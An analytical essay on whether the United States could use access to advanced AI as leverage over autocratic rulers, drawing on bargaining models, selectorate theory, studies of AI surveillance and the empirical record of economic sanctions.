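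This fear can lead a ruler to reject even a demand that carries little risk by itself. Suppose the ruler who would accept the 1 per cent risk of freeing prisoners also sees a one in four chance that giving in now will leave him unable to resist a later demand for an election, with its 50 per cent risk. His total added risk is then about 13.5 per cent. His expected loss of 13.5 is more than the 12 he stands to gain, so he refuses to free the prisoners.

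By this argument, the Gulf monarchies should be more responsive than China to a threat over AI access when the demand is the same size. But the evidence for Drezner's claim about allies is mixed. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, list some earlier studies that found sanctions more successful against allies, some that found them less successful, and some that found no difference. They then ran more than 262,000 regressions, using every combination of 18 possible influences on success. Only severe cost to the target and the involvement of international institutions had a robust link to success at every stage. The finding about cost supports the importance of D, though the study pools many kinds of demand and does not isolate those that threaten a ruler's office.

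The pressure on Israel also worked through an election, and citizens of an autocracy cannot vote out their ruler. Drezner reports that American and Israeli authorities agree that Shamir lost the election because of his refusal. Voters replaced him with a leader who would comply. In an autocracy, the sender has to persuade the ruler himself or hope that insiders remove him.

Sometimes a government gives in to the threat alone. If the sender would really impose the penalty and the target would rather concede than suffer it, both do better by settling first. Drezner (2003) therefore argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful coercion should end before sanctions begin. In a model where both sides know each other's costs and can split the issue however they like, nobody imposes sanctions. Drezner tested this on American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and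 environmental rules, and found that targets conceded more at the threat stage than after sanctions had started.

Those disputes rarely endanger a ruler, and they allow compromise because a tariff can fall by any amount. A government can likewise meet part of a demand by freeing 30 of 100 prisoners, but it cannot partly meet a demand that its ruler leave office. Drezner expects lasting deadlock when the demand is all or nothing and both sides expect to clash again. A demand that a hostile government step down meets both conditions. AI leverage would therefore be most likely to work in private, on friendly governments that still have access to advanced AI and face modest demands. Such successes would be easy to miss because neither government has much reason to publicise them.

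### Whose losses count

A ruler's gains and losses can differ greatly from his country's, and selectorate theory explains why. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues distinguish the selectorate from the winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the winning coalition may include millions of voters, and the practical way to please them is good public policy. In an autocracy it may be a few hundred officers, officials and businessmen, whom the ruler can reward directly with contracts, jobs and licences.

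Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard talk on the theory, describes the ruler's task as paying the coalition just enough that its members wouldn't do better by defecting to a rival. Granting a general's son a licence to run a data centre helps with that task, but better diagnosis in provincial hospitals mostly doesn't. So D can be small for a ruler even when access would transform his country.

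The theory also suggests that part of R comes from the ruler's own supporters. A competitive election would make him, or whoever replaced him, depend on far more people, and each insider's private rewards would shrink. Because insiders can foresee this, a ruler who agreed to a real election might face a coup before it took place.

Rulers can sometimes change the coalition they depend on. In Woo and Verdier's *Sanctions, Rewards and Regime Types*, the target country contains one group that gains from trade or aid and another that gains from isolation. Sanctions enrich and strengthen the second group, which then opposes compliance. In their example, Iran's supreme leader dropped the reformists for hard-liners in 2005, and the UN sanctions that followed helped the Revolutionary Guards gain political and economic power, including control of smuggling businesses. An AI embargo could create a similar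 group of chipmakers and cloud companies that would lose customers if American products returned.

Rewards strengthen those who would benefit from a deal, which favours offering access over threatening to deny it. But Woo and Verdier also warn of extortion, in which a government behaves worse to get a larger reward for stopping. This is an obvious danger in rewarding the release of prisoners, because the police can always arrest more.

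### Could AI be worth more than anything sanctions have withheld?

There is still a strong argument for AI leverage, because D could be enormous. Past sanctions withheld oil revenue, grain, loans and machinery, and countries managed without them at a lower standard of living. If AI comes to do most scientific, military and economic work, a country without it might fall further behind every year. Suppose D is 200, twice the value of staying in power. Even if the ruler can replace half of it and has only 60 per cent trust in the offer, his expected gain is 60, and he accepts the election he refused before.

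The table varies the illustrative numbers, keeping V at 100.

| Case | D | s | q | Expected gain | Highest added risk he would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 12 | 12% |
| No substitutes, complete trust | 40 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 40% |
| Transformative AI | 200 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 60% |
| Transformative AI, if the ruler ignores three-quarters of its value | 50 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15 | 15% |
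| Transformative AI, from a sender he hardly trusts | 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 20% |

Arithmetic alone is therefore no reason to dismiss AI leverage. That leverage depends on whether a ruler would see a D of 200 and whether q would fall as D grew.

A benefit that nobody has yet enjoyed is hard to value. A finance ministry notices within weeks when oil revenue stops, but no ministry records the cures and growth a country missed. A ruler who sees a 10% chance that AI will be worth 400 to him, and otherwise expects nothing, puts D at 40, as in the starting example. This objection should weaken with time. Rulers will learn what AI is worth by watching their neighbours, and a government that already runs its ministries on American models knows what it would lose.

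Rulers also discount gains that go mainly to the nation, and would even if everyone agreed on what AI could do. Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, mentions that during a famine North Korea turned down South Korean food aid that came with a request to let divided families meet. Food is easy to value, and the demand looked small from outside. Either the regime gave little weight to its people's hunger, or it saw more danger in the reunions than foreigners did.

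Some rulers could see national gains from AI as a reason against the deal. Oechslin (2013), in *Targeting Autocrats*, models regimes that respond to sanctions by cutting public goods to make the private sector less productive, which leaves potential challengers with fewer resources. A ruler who thinks this way would want AI for the army and the police, but not AI that made every independent business richer.

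Woo and Verdier's work suggests an exception. In their account, an absolute dictator benefits from the whole country's output because he controls all property and takes what is left over. They find such dictators about as responsive to sanctions and aid as democracies, and limited autocracies the least responsive. If they are right, a secure dictator might highly value national growth from AI. But he can respond to outside pressure because his tenure is secure, and a demand for competitive elections would threaten it.

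Lack of trust may be the most serious obstacle, because it is likely to get worse as AI becomes more valuable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a sender's threats more believable and its assurances less so. A stronger sender can more easily carry out its threat, but it can also more easily make new demands after the target complies. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma and blames it for many of the failures of strong states.

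Cebul and colleagues tested the idea on 1,028 Americans, using an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to disputed islands. They varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam or made further demands. Greater Chinese power made the threat more credible and the assurance less credible, while a record of restraint made the assurance more credible. Because the respondents were citizens of a democracy, not autocrats, the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

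Two past cases show why a ruler today might fear that the United States would attack him even if he gave in. Cebul and colleagues quote Saddam's minister Tariq Aziz telling UN weapons inspectors that "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, got assurances that the United States would not press for his removal, and he gave up his nuclear programme, but in 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government.

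AI could make this problem unusually severe, because a larger lead makes the sender's technology worth more but also lets the sender rewrite the terms more freely later. Scholars call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that shifts the balance of power is hard to enforce because the side that comes out stronger can reopen it. A ruler who held elections would weaken himself at home while the sender grew stronger abroad. In the last row of the table, D is five times as large as in the starting example, but the expected gain rises only from 12 to 20 because q has fallen to 0.2.

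The sender could earn trust by handing over things it can't take back, such as chips or downloadable models, but it would then have to trust the ruler to keep the bargain. Drezner points out that unless both sides deliver at the same time, the one that gets what it wants first may cheat. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea received fuel oil and investment in reactors years before it had to allow full nuclear inspections, and by late 1998 there were signs that it would renege. If the sender offers hosted models instead, the ruler has to trust the sender, which can quickly switch them off. That makes the sender's threat to cut access credible, but its promise of lasting access much less so.

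Small exchanges can help. The sender could trade a batch of chips for the release of a batch of prisoners, then do it again. This would also let the sender build the record of restraint that Cebul and colleagues think powerful states need. An election is hard to divide this way because the ruler takes most of the risk on a single day.

### Access can make the ruler safer

AI also affects R directly, because a government can use it to watch its opponents. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and repression, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

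The best evidence that such surveillance works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of local unrest with police contracts for facial recognition. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest went with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in police purchases the following quarter. Because police buy most where they expect trouble, the researchers couldn't tell whether the technology reduced unrest by simply comparing places with and without it. They looked instead at weather that makes protests more likely, and found that it had less effect in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference.

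Beraja and colleagues found that firms produced about 49 per cent more software, including software for commercial customers, within two years of their first contract from police in a restive area. Spending on repression can therefore raise a country's replacement share as well as its ruler's security, though the researchers do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Other governments can buy the same tools. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, 250 of them by Chinese firms and 215 by American firms. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, a pattern that did not appear for other advanced technologies. The buyers' political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. The purchases may not have caused the deterioration,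 since a government that is cracking down takes many other measures at the same time.

These findings suggest that a sender offering AI in return for an election could help the ruler win it. Suppose the package includes tools that let him track organisers and read their messages, and that these cut the added risk from holding an election from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. His expected loss falls to 10, which is below his gain of 12, so he signs the deal.

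The sender could try to leave surveillance out of the package. That is hard with general-purpose chips and models, which can process camera footage as well as medical scans. Excluding surveillance would also remove the part a nervous ruler may value most, so D would fall and the offer would become easier to refuse.

How far AI can lower R is in dispute. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that it can identify known suspects, but doubt that it can pick out unknown opponents from a whole population. If ten people in a million are a real threat, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Police would make new enemies by acting on every alert, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would cause them to miss real threats.

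Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A system that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would flag about 100 innocent people, few enough for officers to check by hand. Their stronger points are that people learn to avoid whatever the system looks for and that local officials distort the data they send to the capital. In Iran, cameras did not stop millions from protesting in January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

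The ruler's decision depends on the risk he thinks he faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian think leaders easily mistake measurement for knowledge. A ruler who overrated his surveillance might agree to an election and then lose it. That would be real political change, but the sender would have to supply the surveillance first, with no way of knowing that it would fail.

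## How often past sanctions reached their aims

Researchers who have counted the successes among past sanctions report rates from about 4 per cent to more than half. Much of the gap comes from how they define success and whether they count threats of sanctions as well as sanctions imposed.

### The Hufbauer count

The best-known count comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a book that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott first published in 1985. Barbara Oegg joined them for the third edition in 2007. The book counts episodes, each of which is one campaign by a sender or coalition against one target for one set of aims. A change of aims starts a new episode, so Cuba, Iran and North Korea each appear more than once.

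The team gives each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its aim and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies them and counts 9 or more as a success. An episode therefore needs at least a 3 on both, since 4 × 2 is only 8. A 3 for the result means the outcome was somewhat successful, so partial gains can count as successes.

In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014), Hufbauer updated the count and found 76 successes in 224 episodes, or 34 per cent, by what he calls "tolerant standards".

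| Aim | Successes, 1914–1969 | Successes, 1970–2014 | Rate, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 7 of 11 | 16 of 35 | 50% |
| Regime change and democratisation | 7 of 17 | 22 of 73 | 32% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 20% |
| Weakening a rival's military | 3 of 9 | 7 of 23 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 2 of 16 | 8 of 20 | 28% |
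| All episodes | 23 of 63 | 53 of 161 | 34% |

Sanctions succeed most often when their demands are modest, as bargaining theory predicts. Since 1970, sanctions seeking regime change or democracy have succeeded 30 per cent of the time, about as often as sanctions with other ambitious aims, which together succeeded in 15 of 53 cases, or 28 per cent. (Hufbauer's text gives 22 per cent, which doesn't match his table.) The 30 per cent rate is surprisingly high for demands that could remove a ruler from office. One reason is that the category includes bringing down an unfriendly government, whatever replaces it, so a success may leave the country no freer.

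Hufbauer reports that sanctions in the 204 episodes of the 2007 edition succeeded against 27 per cent of autocracies, 34 per cent of mixed regimes and 47 per cent of democracies. They succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the sender and target had been on cordial terms and 18 per cent where they had been antagonists. He adds that most of the successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it.

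When the United States imposed sanctions alone, it succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 but only 11 of 54 afterwards. This is a bad sign for an American attempt to use AI access as leverage without the Dutch, Japanese and other governments that control parts of the supply chain.

Any such count also depends on when the sanctions are judged. In 2014 Hufbauer provisionally graded the sanctions on Iran and Russia as marginal failures, but Iran signed a nuclear deal the next year. He gave the Russian sanctions some credit because Vladimir Putin's ambitions did not, for the moment, extend to the whole of Ukraine. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

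### Pape's recount

Both optimists and sceptics cite the Hufbauer book, as the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) pointed out. Its harshest critic was the political scientist Robert Pape. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes that the second edition had claimed among 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. He credited sanctions with a success only if:

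- the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded;
- the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions before the target changed course;
- no other explanation for the change was more credible.

Pape accepted only five of the 40 reported successes. He attributed 18 of the others to force, including invasions, guerrilla wars and foreign-backed coups. He found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and considered three too unclear to judge. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4 per cent. He also argued that 30 of the 115 cases should not have been counted, which would raise the rate to five in 85, or 6 per cent.

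The five remaining successes mostly concerned small matters. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners, for example, and Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. In the most substantial case, Nepal's king gave up power to a pro-democracy government 13 months after India partly closed the border. But India was objecting to Nepal's purchase of anti-aircraft guns from China, not to its form of government, and Pape thinks the king fell because of a domestic crisis in which the quarrel with India was secondary.

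Pape's recount most weakens the claim that sanctions can change governments. The second edition had reported 11 successes in 21 attempts to destabilise a government, its best result for any aim. Pape counted none of the 11 as a success. By his account, American-sponsored coups removed the governments of Iran, Laos, Brazil, South Vietnam and Chile. Tanzanian troops drove out Idi Amin in Uganda, guerrillas defeated the ruler of Nicaragua, and military threats decided the outcome in Rhodesia and the Dominican Republic. Finland's dispute with the Soviet Union was about trade. Only Lesotho remained doubtful, because South Africa had put severe pressure on its economy and sent in commandos at the same time. Chile also shows that the category can mislead, since the government that fell there was elected.

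Elliott (1998) replied in *The Sanctions Glass* that Pape had mistaken the book's purpose. She and her co-authors wanted to know whether sanctions had contributed to an outcome, not whether they had caused it. Pape (1998) stood by his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

When a concession comes soon after a military threat and long after sanctions began, Pape credits the threat unless the target's own leaders said otherwise. As Elliott argues, this rule can hide a real contribution from sanctions. In Rhodesia, the white government's economic and military position worsened together from the mid-1970s, and Elliott finds it hard to see how anyone could give all the credit to the guerrillas. But Pape's question, whether sanctions work without force, is the better one for a plan that relies on AI access alone. Elliott's question of whether they contribute alongside force suits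 a plan like Amodei's in 2024, which put a superior military behind the offer of access.

Pape also excludes embargoes meant only to hold back a rival's military, because he considers them denial rather than coercion. His count would therefore leave out the American chip controls on China. The Hufbauer team does include such embargoes, in a category for attempts to weaken a rival's military, and reports a success rate of 31 per cent for that category.

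In Pape's data, even sanctions that did severe economic damage rarely succeeded. Eight targets lost 4.6 per cent or more of their national product, and the only clear success among them was Nepal, which lost the least. Iraq later lost 48 per cent and still did not give way. These cases give reason to doubt that a ruler would yield if going without AI did enough harm. The evidence isn't conclusive, partly because there are only eight cases and partly because Bapat and colleagues, using far more data, found that costly sanctions work more often.

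### What changes when threats count

Hufbauer and Pape mostly counted sanctions that governments had imposed, so they missed most targets that gave in to a threat alone. This can greatly distort the success rate. Suppose a sender makes 100 demands and 50 targets comply when threatened. It then imposes sanctions on the other 50, and 10 of those give in. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20 per cent, although 60 per cent of the demands succeeded.

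The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset is meant to correct for this. It covers 888 cases between 1971 and 2000 in which a sender threatened sanctions, imposed them, or both. Bapat and colleagues analysed 842 of them. In 664, the sender made a threat first, and their figures imply that exactly half of those cases ended before the sender imposed sanctions, because the target gave in or the sender backed down. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, targets changed their policies in more than half of all TIES cases.

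That figure overstates how often sanctions bring political change. TIES includes many ordinary trade disputes, and Bapat and colleagues count a negotiated settlement as a success, so settling a tariff dispute raises the success rate as much as freeing political opponents does.

Still, the TIES data cast doubt on one of Hufbauer's best-known findings, that sanctions succeed more often against democracies (47 per cent) than against autocracies (27 per cent). When Bapat and colleagues analysed threats and imposed sanctions together, they found that senders tended to do better against targets that were not democracies. They also found that sanctions worked less well when they restricted exports to the target, as a ban on chip sales does. Neither pattern is firm, since each was statistically significant in only about half of their regressions. But the gap Hufbauer's team found seems more likely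 to reflect the cases it studied than a general rule.

### The largest list

The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger and more recent, but it leaves out threats. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) present its fourth release in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*. They open a new case when they find a distinct official document, such as an American executive order, or a media report of a new sanction, so one long campaign can produce several cases. They warn against reading a rise in the number of cases as an equal rise in economic damage.

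For each aim, the team records whether the sanctions succeeded fully, succeeded partly, led to a negotiated settlement, failed or are still in force. It relies on public documents and announcements from the governments that imposed the sanctions, so those governments heavily influence what is recorded as a success. A government that is tired of a dispute and wants to trade again has a reason to announce progress.

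Defending human rights is the most common aim of sanctions, with 455 cases. Felbermayr and colleagues report that about 40 per cent of these ended in total or partial success, 5 per cent in a settlement and 15 per cent in failure, while 40 per cent were still in force. Sanctions therefore succeeded in about 40 per cent of all cases but about two-thirds of finished ones, so advocates and critics can each choose an accurate figure that suits them.

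Senders cited the promotion of democracy in 400 cases and the destabilisation of a regime in 95. Attempts to destabilise a regime failed more often than they succeeded or ended in a settlement. The survey also describes a 2023 analysis of the same database by Caetano and colleagues, which found that targets were more likely to comply when the sender wanted to promote democracy and less likely when it wanted to change the regime.

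This contrast seems odd, because a demand for democracy is often a demand for a change of regime. It may arise partly because the database covers the restoration of democracy. Officers who have just seized power have a weak grip on it, and the elected government they removed may be waiting to return. A ruling party with decades in office and no organised opposition is much harder to coerce. The finding may therefore be of some relevance to reversing a recent coup in a country with AI data centres, but of very little relevance to China.

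Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues (2020) found in *The global sanctions data base* that the success rate of sanctions rose until 1995 and then fell. Political Capital (2022), a Hungarian research institute, put the later rate at around 30 per cent. *Effectiveness of Economic Sanctions*, from the Irish institute IIEA, gives an average of 42 per cent for 1950 to 2022.

Some of the decline in success may come from how sanctions are counted. About 95 per cent of the sanctions that governments began in the 2020s are still in force, so any count that treats them as not yet successful will show a fall. Felbermayr and colleagues' survey suggests another cause. In earlier decades a large country could often get its way with a small one by threat alone, but the spread of world trade gave small countries other partners, so threats became less effective and senders had to carry out more of them. If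 that is right, threats to withhold the most advanced chips may work more as threats did in those earlier decades, because so few companies can supply the chips, but threats to withhold downloadable models would not, because anyone can supply those.

### How much to trust the patterns

Researchers may also have exaggerated how much certain factors affect the success of sanctions, because journals prefer clear results. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, gathered 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. The estimates covered the effects of trade between sender and target, their earlier relations, and how long the sanctions lasted. If less precise estimates tend to be larger, the likely reason is that weak findings went unpublished. Demena and van Bergeijk found this pattern for all three factors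 and describe it as modest to substantial.

After correcting for it, they still found that sanctions succeed more often when they are brief and when the countries involved have strong trade and good relations. So the difference between friends and enemies is probably real, even if it is smaller than published studies suggest. The effect of duration is harder to interpret. In Hufbauer's data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5, but senders usually lift sanctions once they succeed, which by itself makes the successful ones shorter.

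Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the Hufbauer book's data with a different statistical method and found most of the relationships behind its policy advice statistically insignificant. Neither Drury nor Demena and van Bergeijk corrected the success rates. Publication bias affects estimates of why sanctions work, whereas the 34 per cent is a simple count whose accuracy depends on how the cases were scored.

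### Choosing cases to compare with AI

Forecasting from these counts requires choosing a reference class, the past cases used as a guide to the new one. This choice matters more than any later calculation, as two hypothetical campaigns illustrate. In one, the United States offers China advanced chips in return for competitive elections. In the other, it tells a small, friendly autocracy that it will receive the chips for its new data centre only if it frees its political prisoners.

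| Past cases | Success rate | Which campaign they resemble |
|---|---|---|
| All Hufbauer episodes | 34% | Both, loosely |
| Autocratic targets | 27% | Both |
| Antagonistic earlier relations | 18% | China |
| Cordial earlier relations | 46% | The small autocracy |
| United States acting alone since 1970 | 20% | Either, if allies stay out |
| Regime change and democratisation since 1970 | 30% | China |
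| Modest policy change since 1970 | 46% | The small autocracy |
| Attempts to destabilise a government, by Pape's standard | 0 of 21 | China |
| TIES cases, with threats included | Over 50% | The small autocracy |

For China, the 18 per cent success rate against antagonists is a better starting estimate than the overall average, but it is still too high. Most of those successes involved force or the threat of it, and they covered every kind of demand, including small ones. Hufbauer writes that neither the Soviet Union, nor China, nor modern Russia has been amenable to Western sanctions. Unlike China, most targets in his data were far smaller than the countries that sanctioned them.

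The economic damage may also be too small. An article from CEPR, a network of economists, reports that sanctions fail 80 per cent of the time when they cost the target less than 2 per cent of its national output. China can replace part of what it is denied, so its losses today may not reach that level. It could lose much more if AI becomes as productive as its developers expect.

Pape's recount found no successes in 21 attempts, which is compatible with a chance of success anywhere from zero to roughly one in eight. If each attempt independently had a 13 per cent chance, all 21 would still fail about one time in 20. A forecast of a few per cent at most seems reasonable for a demand as large as competitive elections, made of a country as large as China. The counts inform that forecast, but it also depends on judgement.

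The threat looks much more likely to succeed against the small autocracy, because the demand is modest and relations are good. The sender hasn't yet carried out its threat, so the TIES cases are relevant. Most of the comparable success rates fall between a quarter and a half. But if Washington asked the same ruler for a competitive election, the demand would no longer be modest. Even with good relations, the forecast would fall towards the 30 per cent success rate for regime change and democratisation, or well below it on Pape's standard.

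A target's dependence on the sender may help sanctions less than it appears to. Pape thought it plausible that sanctions work best on a country whose trade depends entirely on the sender, but he found only weak evidence, because the outcomes in both of his examples, Nepal and Lesotho, have other explanations. Both countries also relied on one neighbour for access to almost everything, whereas a state that depends on American chips can still buy food, fuel and weapons elsewhere.

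### Why the rates don't multiply

China is an autocracy (27 per cent), an antagonist (18 per cent) and the target of a demand for democracy (30 per cent). Each success rate is a rough estimate of the chance of the same event, China giving in, drawn from a different set of overlapping cases. Multiplying the three rates gives about 1.5 per cent, but that calculation is for the chance that three unrelated events all happen.

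An invented example shows the error. Suppose there are 200 episodes, half against enemies and half against friends. Sanctions work on 20 per cent of the enemies and 45 per cent of the friends, regardless of the type of government. If 80 of the 100 enemies are autocracies, but only 20 of the 100 friends are, sanctions succeed against 25 of the 100 autocracies and 40 of the 100 democracies. Sanctions appear to work much less often against autocracies only because more of them are enemies. The true chance of success against a hostile autocracy is 20 per cent, but multiplying the 25 per cent rate for autocracies by the 20 per cent rate for enemies gives 5 per cent.

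Hostility and autocracy might instead reinforce each other, making a hostile autocracy harder to influence than the success rate for either hostile states or autocracies suggests. To test this, a researcher would have to look only at hostile autocracies that faced a demand for democracy, and preferably only at those that lost access to an advanced technology. Too few cases meet all these conditions for a percentage to mean much.

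### The cases nobody tried

Even a perfect record of past sanctions would cover only the attempts that governments chose to make, and some of those were never serious. Hufbauer cites the mild American sanctions on China after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989. The public wanted a response, but informed officials hardly expected China to change. Counting such episodes as failures makes determined pressure look weaker than it is.

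Other choices make pressure look more effective. Governments have reason to avoid expensive campaigns they expect to lose, so the hardest targets may be underrepresented in the data. If the Biden officials who had given up on changing China were right, past success rates overstate the chance of success against China because governments have avoided attempts like this one.

The two imaginary campaigns also differ in timing. The small autocracy still has access it could lose, so a threat alone might win a concession. China has been under the chip controls since October 2022 and has already done much of the work of adapting to them. A sender can no longer win an easy concession from China by threatening to withhold chips it already withholds. The sender would have to offer to lift the controls, and the success rates for threats don't show how Beijing would respond to that offer.

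## What statistical studies find sanctions do to authoritarian rule

Most studies that compare many countries with and without sanctions over many years find that democracy or human rights got worse under sanctions, though a few find that they improved. These studies measure elections, repression and the survival of rulers, which can differ from whether the sender got what it demanded. If a ruler holds the election that foreign governments demanded and arrests the opposition a week later, a dataset may count this as a success for the sender, although nobody in the country has become freer.

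### Sanctioned countries and their closest matches

Western governments often impose sanctions over democracy after a coup or a stolen election, when the country is already in trouble. A researcher who simply compared sanctioned countries with the rest of the world would therefore blame sanctions for damage the coup had done.

*Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions on democracy and human rights* compares each sanctioned country with similar countries that were not sanctioned. It covers sanctions that the United Nations, the United States or the European Union imposed between 1990 and 2021 to promote democracy or protect human rights. Researchers call these "democratic sanctions". They began 86 times, against 68 of the 181 countries in the data.

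The method compares each sanctioned country with every country that had the same record of sanctions over the previous four years but faced none that year. Suitable matches existed for 60 of the 86 cases. The method gives most weight to the countries that best resemble the sanctioned one in four respects: recent coups or fraudulent elections, pro-democracy protest, closeness to the West in UN votes, and any increase in civil conflict. Burundi, for example, came under sanctions in 2015 after its president's power grab. Its comparison group weights Ethiopia, Nigeria and Azerbaijan heavily and Norway hardly at all.

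The last step is a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares how much the sanctioned country and its matches have changed since the year before sanctions. Suppose the sanctioned country's democracy score falls from 0.40 to 0.30 while its matches fall from 0.42 to 0.40. The sanctioned country fell by 0.10 and its matches by 0.02, so the estimated effect of sanctions is a loss of 0.08. Because the estimate uses only changes, it isn't affected if one country was always somewhat less democratic than the others.

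On a democracy index that runs from 0 to 1, sanctioned countries lost about 0.06 relative to the countries they were matched with in the year sanctions began. The gap was 0.08 a year later and 0.07 the year after that. All three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. For scale, Uzbekistan and Vietnam were about 0.06 apart in 2022.

The human rights measure covers torture, execution and arbitrary imprisonment. Sanctioned countries lost 0.26 points on a nine-point scale in the first year, and by the third year after that the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This result is less reliable than the one for democracy because sanctioned countries were already on a somewhat different trend from unsanctioned countries before sanctions began.

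Matching can adjust only for measured causes. For example, after coups in two countries, Western diplomats might know that one junta is planning a purge and that the other means to hold elections soon, so their governments sanction only the first. The two countries would look alike in the data, but the sanctioned one would have done worse even without sanctions. The article acknowledges that sanctioned countries still had slightly more coups and fraudulent elections than their matches after weighting, so its estimates may be a little too large. The drop in the first year is the most doubtful, since a coup immediately lowers a country's score, with or without sanctions.

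Sanctions over matters other than democracy, such as drug trafficking or weapons proliferation, had no strong effect on democracy or human rights. This is evidence against the idea that any country bad enough to attract sanctions was going to decline anyway, though it isn't decisive, because those sanctions are less likely to follow a coup. The result also fits the bargaining theory, because a demand for democracy gives the ruler more reason to crack down than a demand about drugs does. If the theory is right, the present chip controls on China, which carry no political demand, should have little effect on Chinese politics in either direction. Adding a demand for elections could make repression worse.

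Targeting sanctions at political elites does not seem to have made them less harmful to democracy. In the early to mid-1990s, about a quarter of sanctioned countries faced asset freezes and travel bans on their political elites, and by the 2020s about 60 per cent did. The losses for democracy after 2005 were no smaller than before, and may have been larger.

The article measures only the first few years of sanctions and leaves out countries that were under them for almost the whole period. Its findings also apply more to fragile governments than to settled dictatorships, because a country with no real elections is already near the bottom of the index and its score can't fall much further.

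### Why other researchers found gains

Using data from 1972 to 2000, Peksen and Drury (2010) found in *Coercive or corrosive* that sanctions reduced democratic freedoms immediately and over the longer term, and that comprehensive sanctions did more damage than limited ones.

Wahman and von Soest (2015), in *Are democratic sanctions really counterproductive?*, separated sanctions on authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010 by the sender's stated goal, since an embargo over nuclear weapons should not be expected to produce elections. Sanctions as a whole were not associated with higher democracy scores, but those aimed at democracy were. In *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, their summary for E-International Relations, they add that no category of sanctions made countries less democratic on average.

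The sender's goal can't be the whole explanation, because *Re-examining the effects* also looked at sanctions over democracy and human rights and still found a loss. The choice of starting point probably explains part of the difference. Wahman and von Soest included only countries that were already undemocratic when sanctions began. Suppose officers overthrow an elected president, Western governments respond with sanctions, and three years later the officers hold a managed election. The country is now more democratic than it was the day after the coup, when sanctions were about to begin, but less democratic than it was the year before. If the comparison starts from the year before, the matching method will attribute part of that loss to sanctions unless the matched countries had equally damaging coups.

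Experts who judge sanctions case by case are more optimistic still, and often rate well over half of the campaigns for democracy and human rights as successes. They mostly judge whether the target did what the sender asked, rather than how democratic it became. When President Alberto Fujimori of Peru suspended the legislature in 1992, the United States withheld aid and blocked loans, and he agreed to hold elections and restore the institutions he had closed. An expert can fairly call that a success, but Fujimori still dominated Peruvian politics until 2000, and a yearly index of democracy would show only a partial recovery.

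Research on rights partly supports the pessimists. In 2020 the economists Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier modelled how countries imposing sanctions choose their targets, and found that sanctions had no effect on basic human rights, improved women's rights, and significantly worsened political rights and civil liberties. Their study, like *Re-examining the effects*, found clearer harm to political freedom than to physical safety.

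These studies make it hard to argue that sanctions meant to promote democracy usually succeed. Wahman and von Soest's result still deserves some weight because they studied only authoritarian governments, the kind that proposals about AI access address. The improvement they found was mostly limited. These sanctions rarely created liberal democracies, and more often a closed regime gave way to electoral authoritarianism, in which several parties compete on terms that favour the incumbent.

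The record of threats is worse. *Re-examining the effects* notes that explicit threats of sanctions over democracy or human rights rarely make the target give in, although threats work fairly often in trade disputes. This makes it less likely that a small, friendly autocracy would free its political prisoners merely because Washington threatened to withhold chips.

### When the ruler falls

Sanctions might bring change without any concession if they drive the ruler from office. Marinov (2005) found in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* that sanctions make leaders less secure, and argued that coercion can't succeed unless they do, because a leader who risks nothing by refusing has no reason to concede.

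Here too the choice of targets complicates the evidence. Senders may prefer to pressure leaders who already look vulnerable, some of whom would have fallen anyway. Licht (2015), in *Hazards or Hassles*, accounted for such differences in risk, used better data on how leaders lose office, and found a much smaller effect, concluding that "sanctions rarely destabilize their targets."

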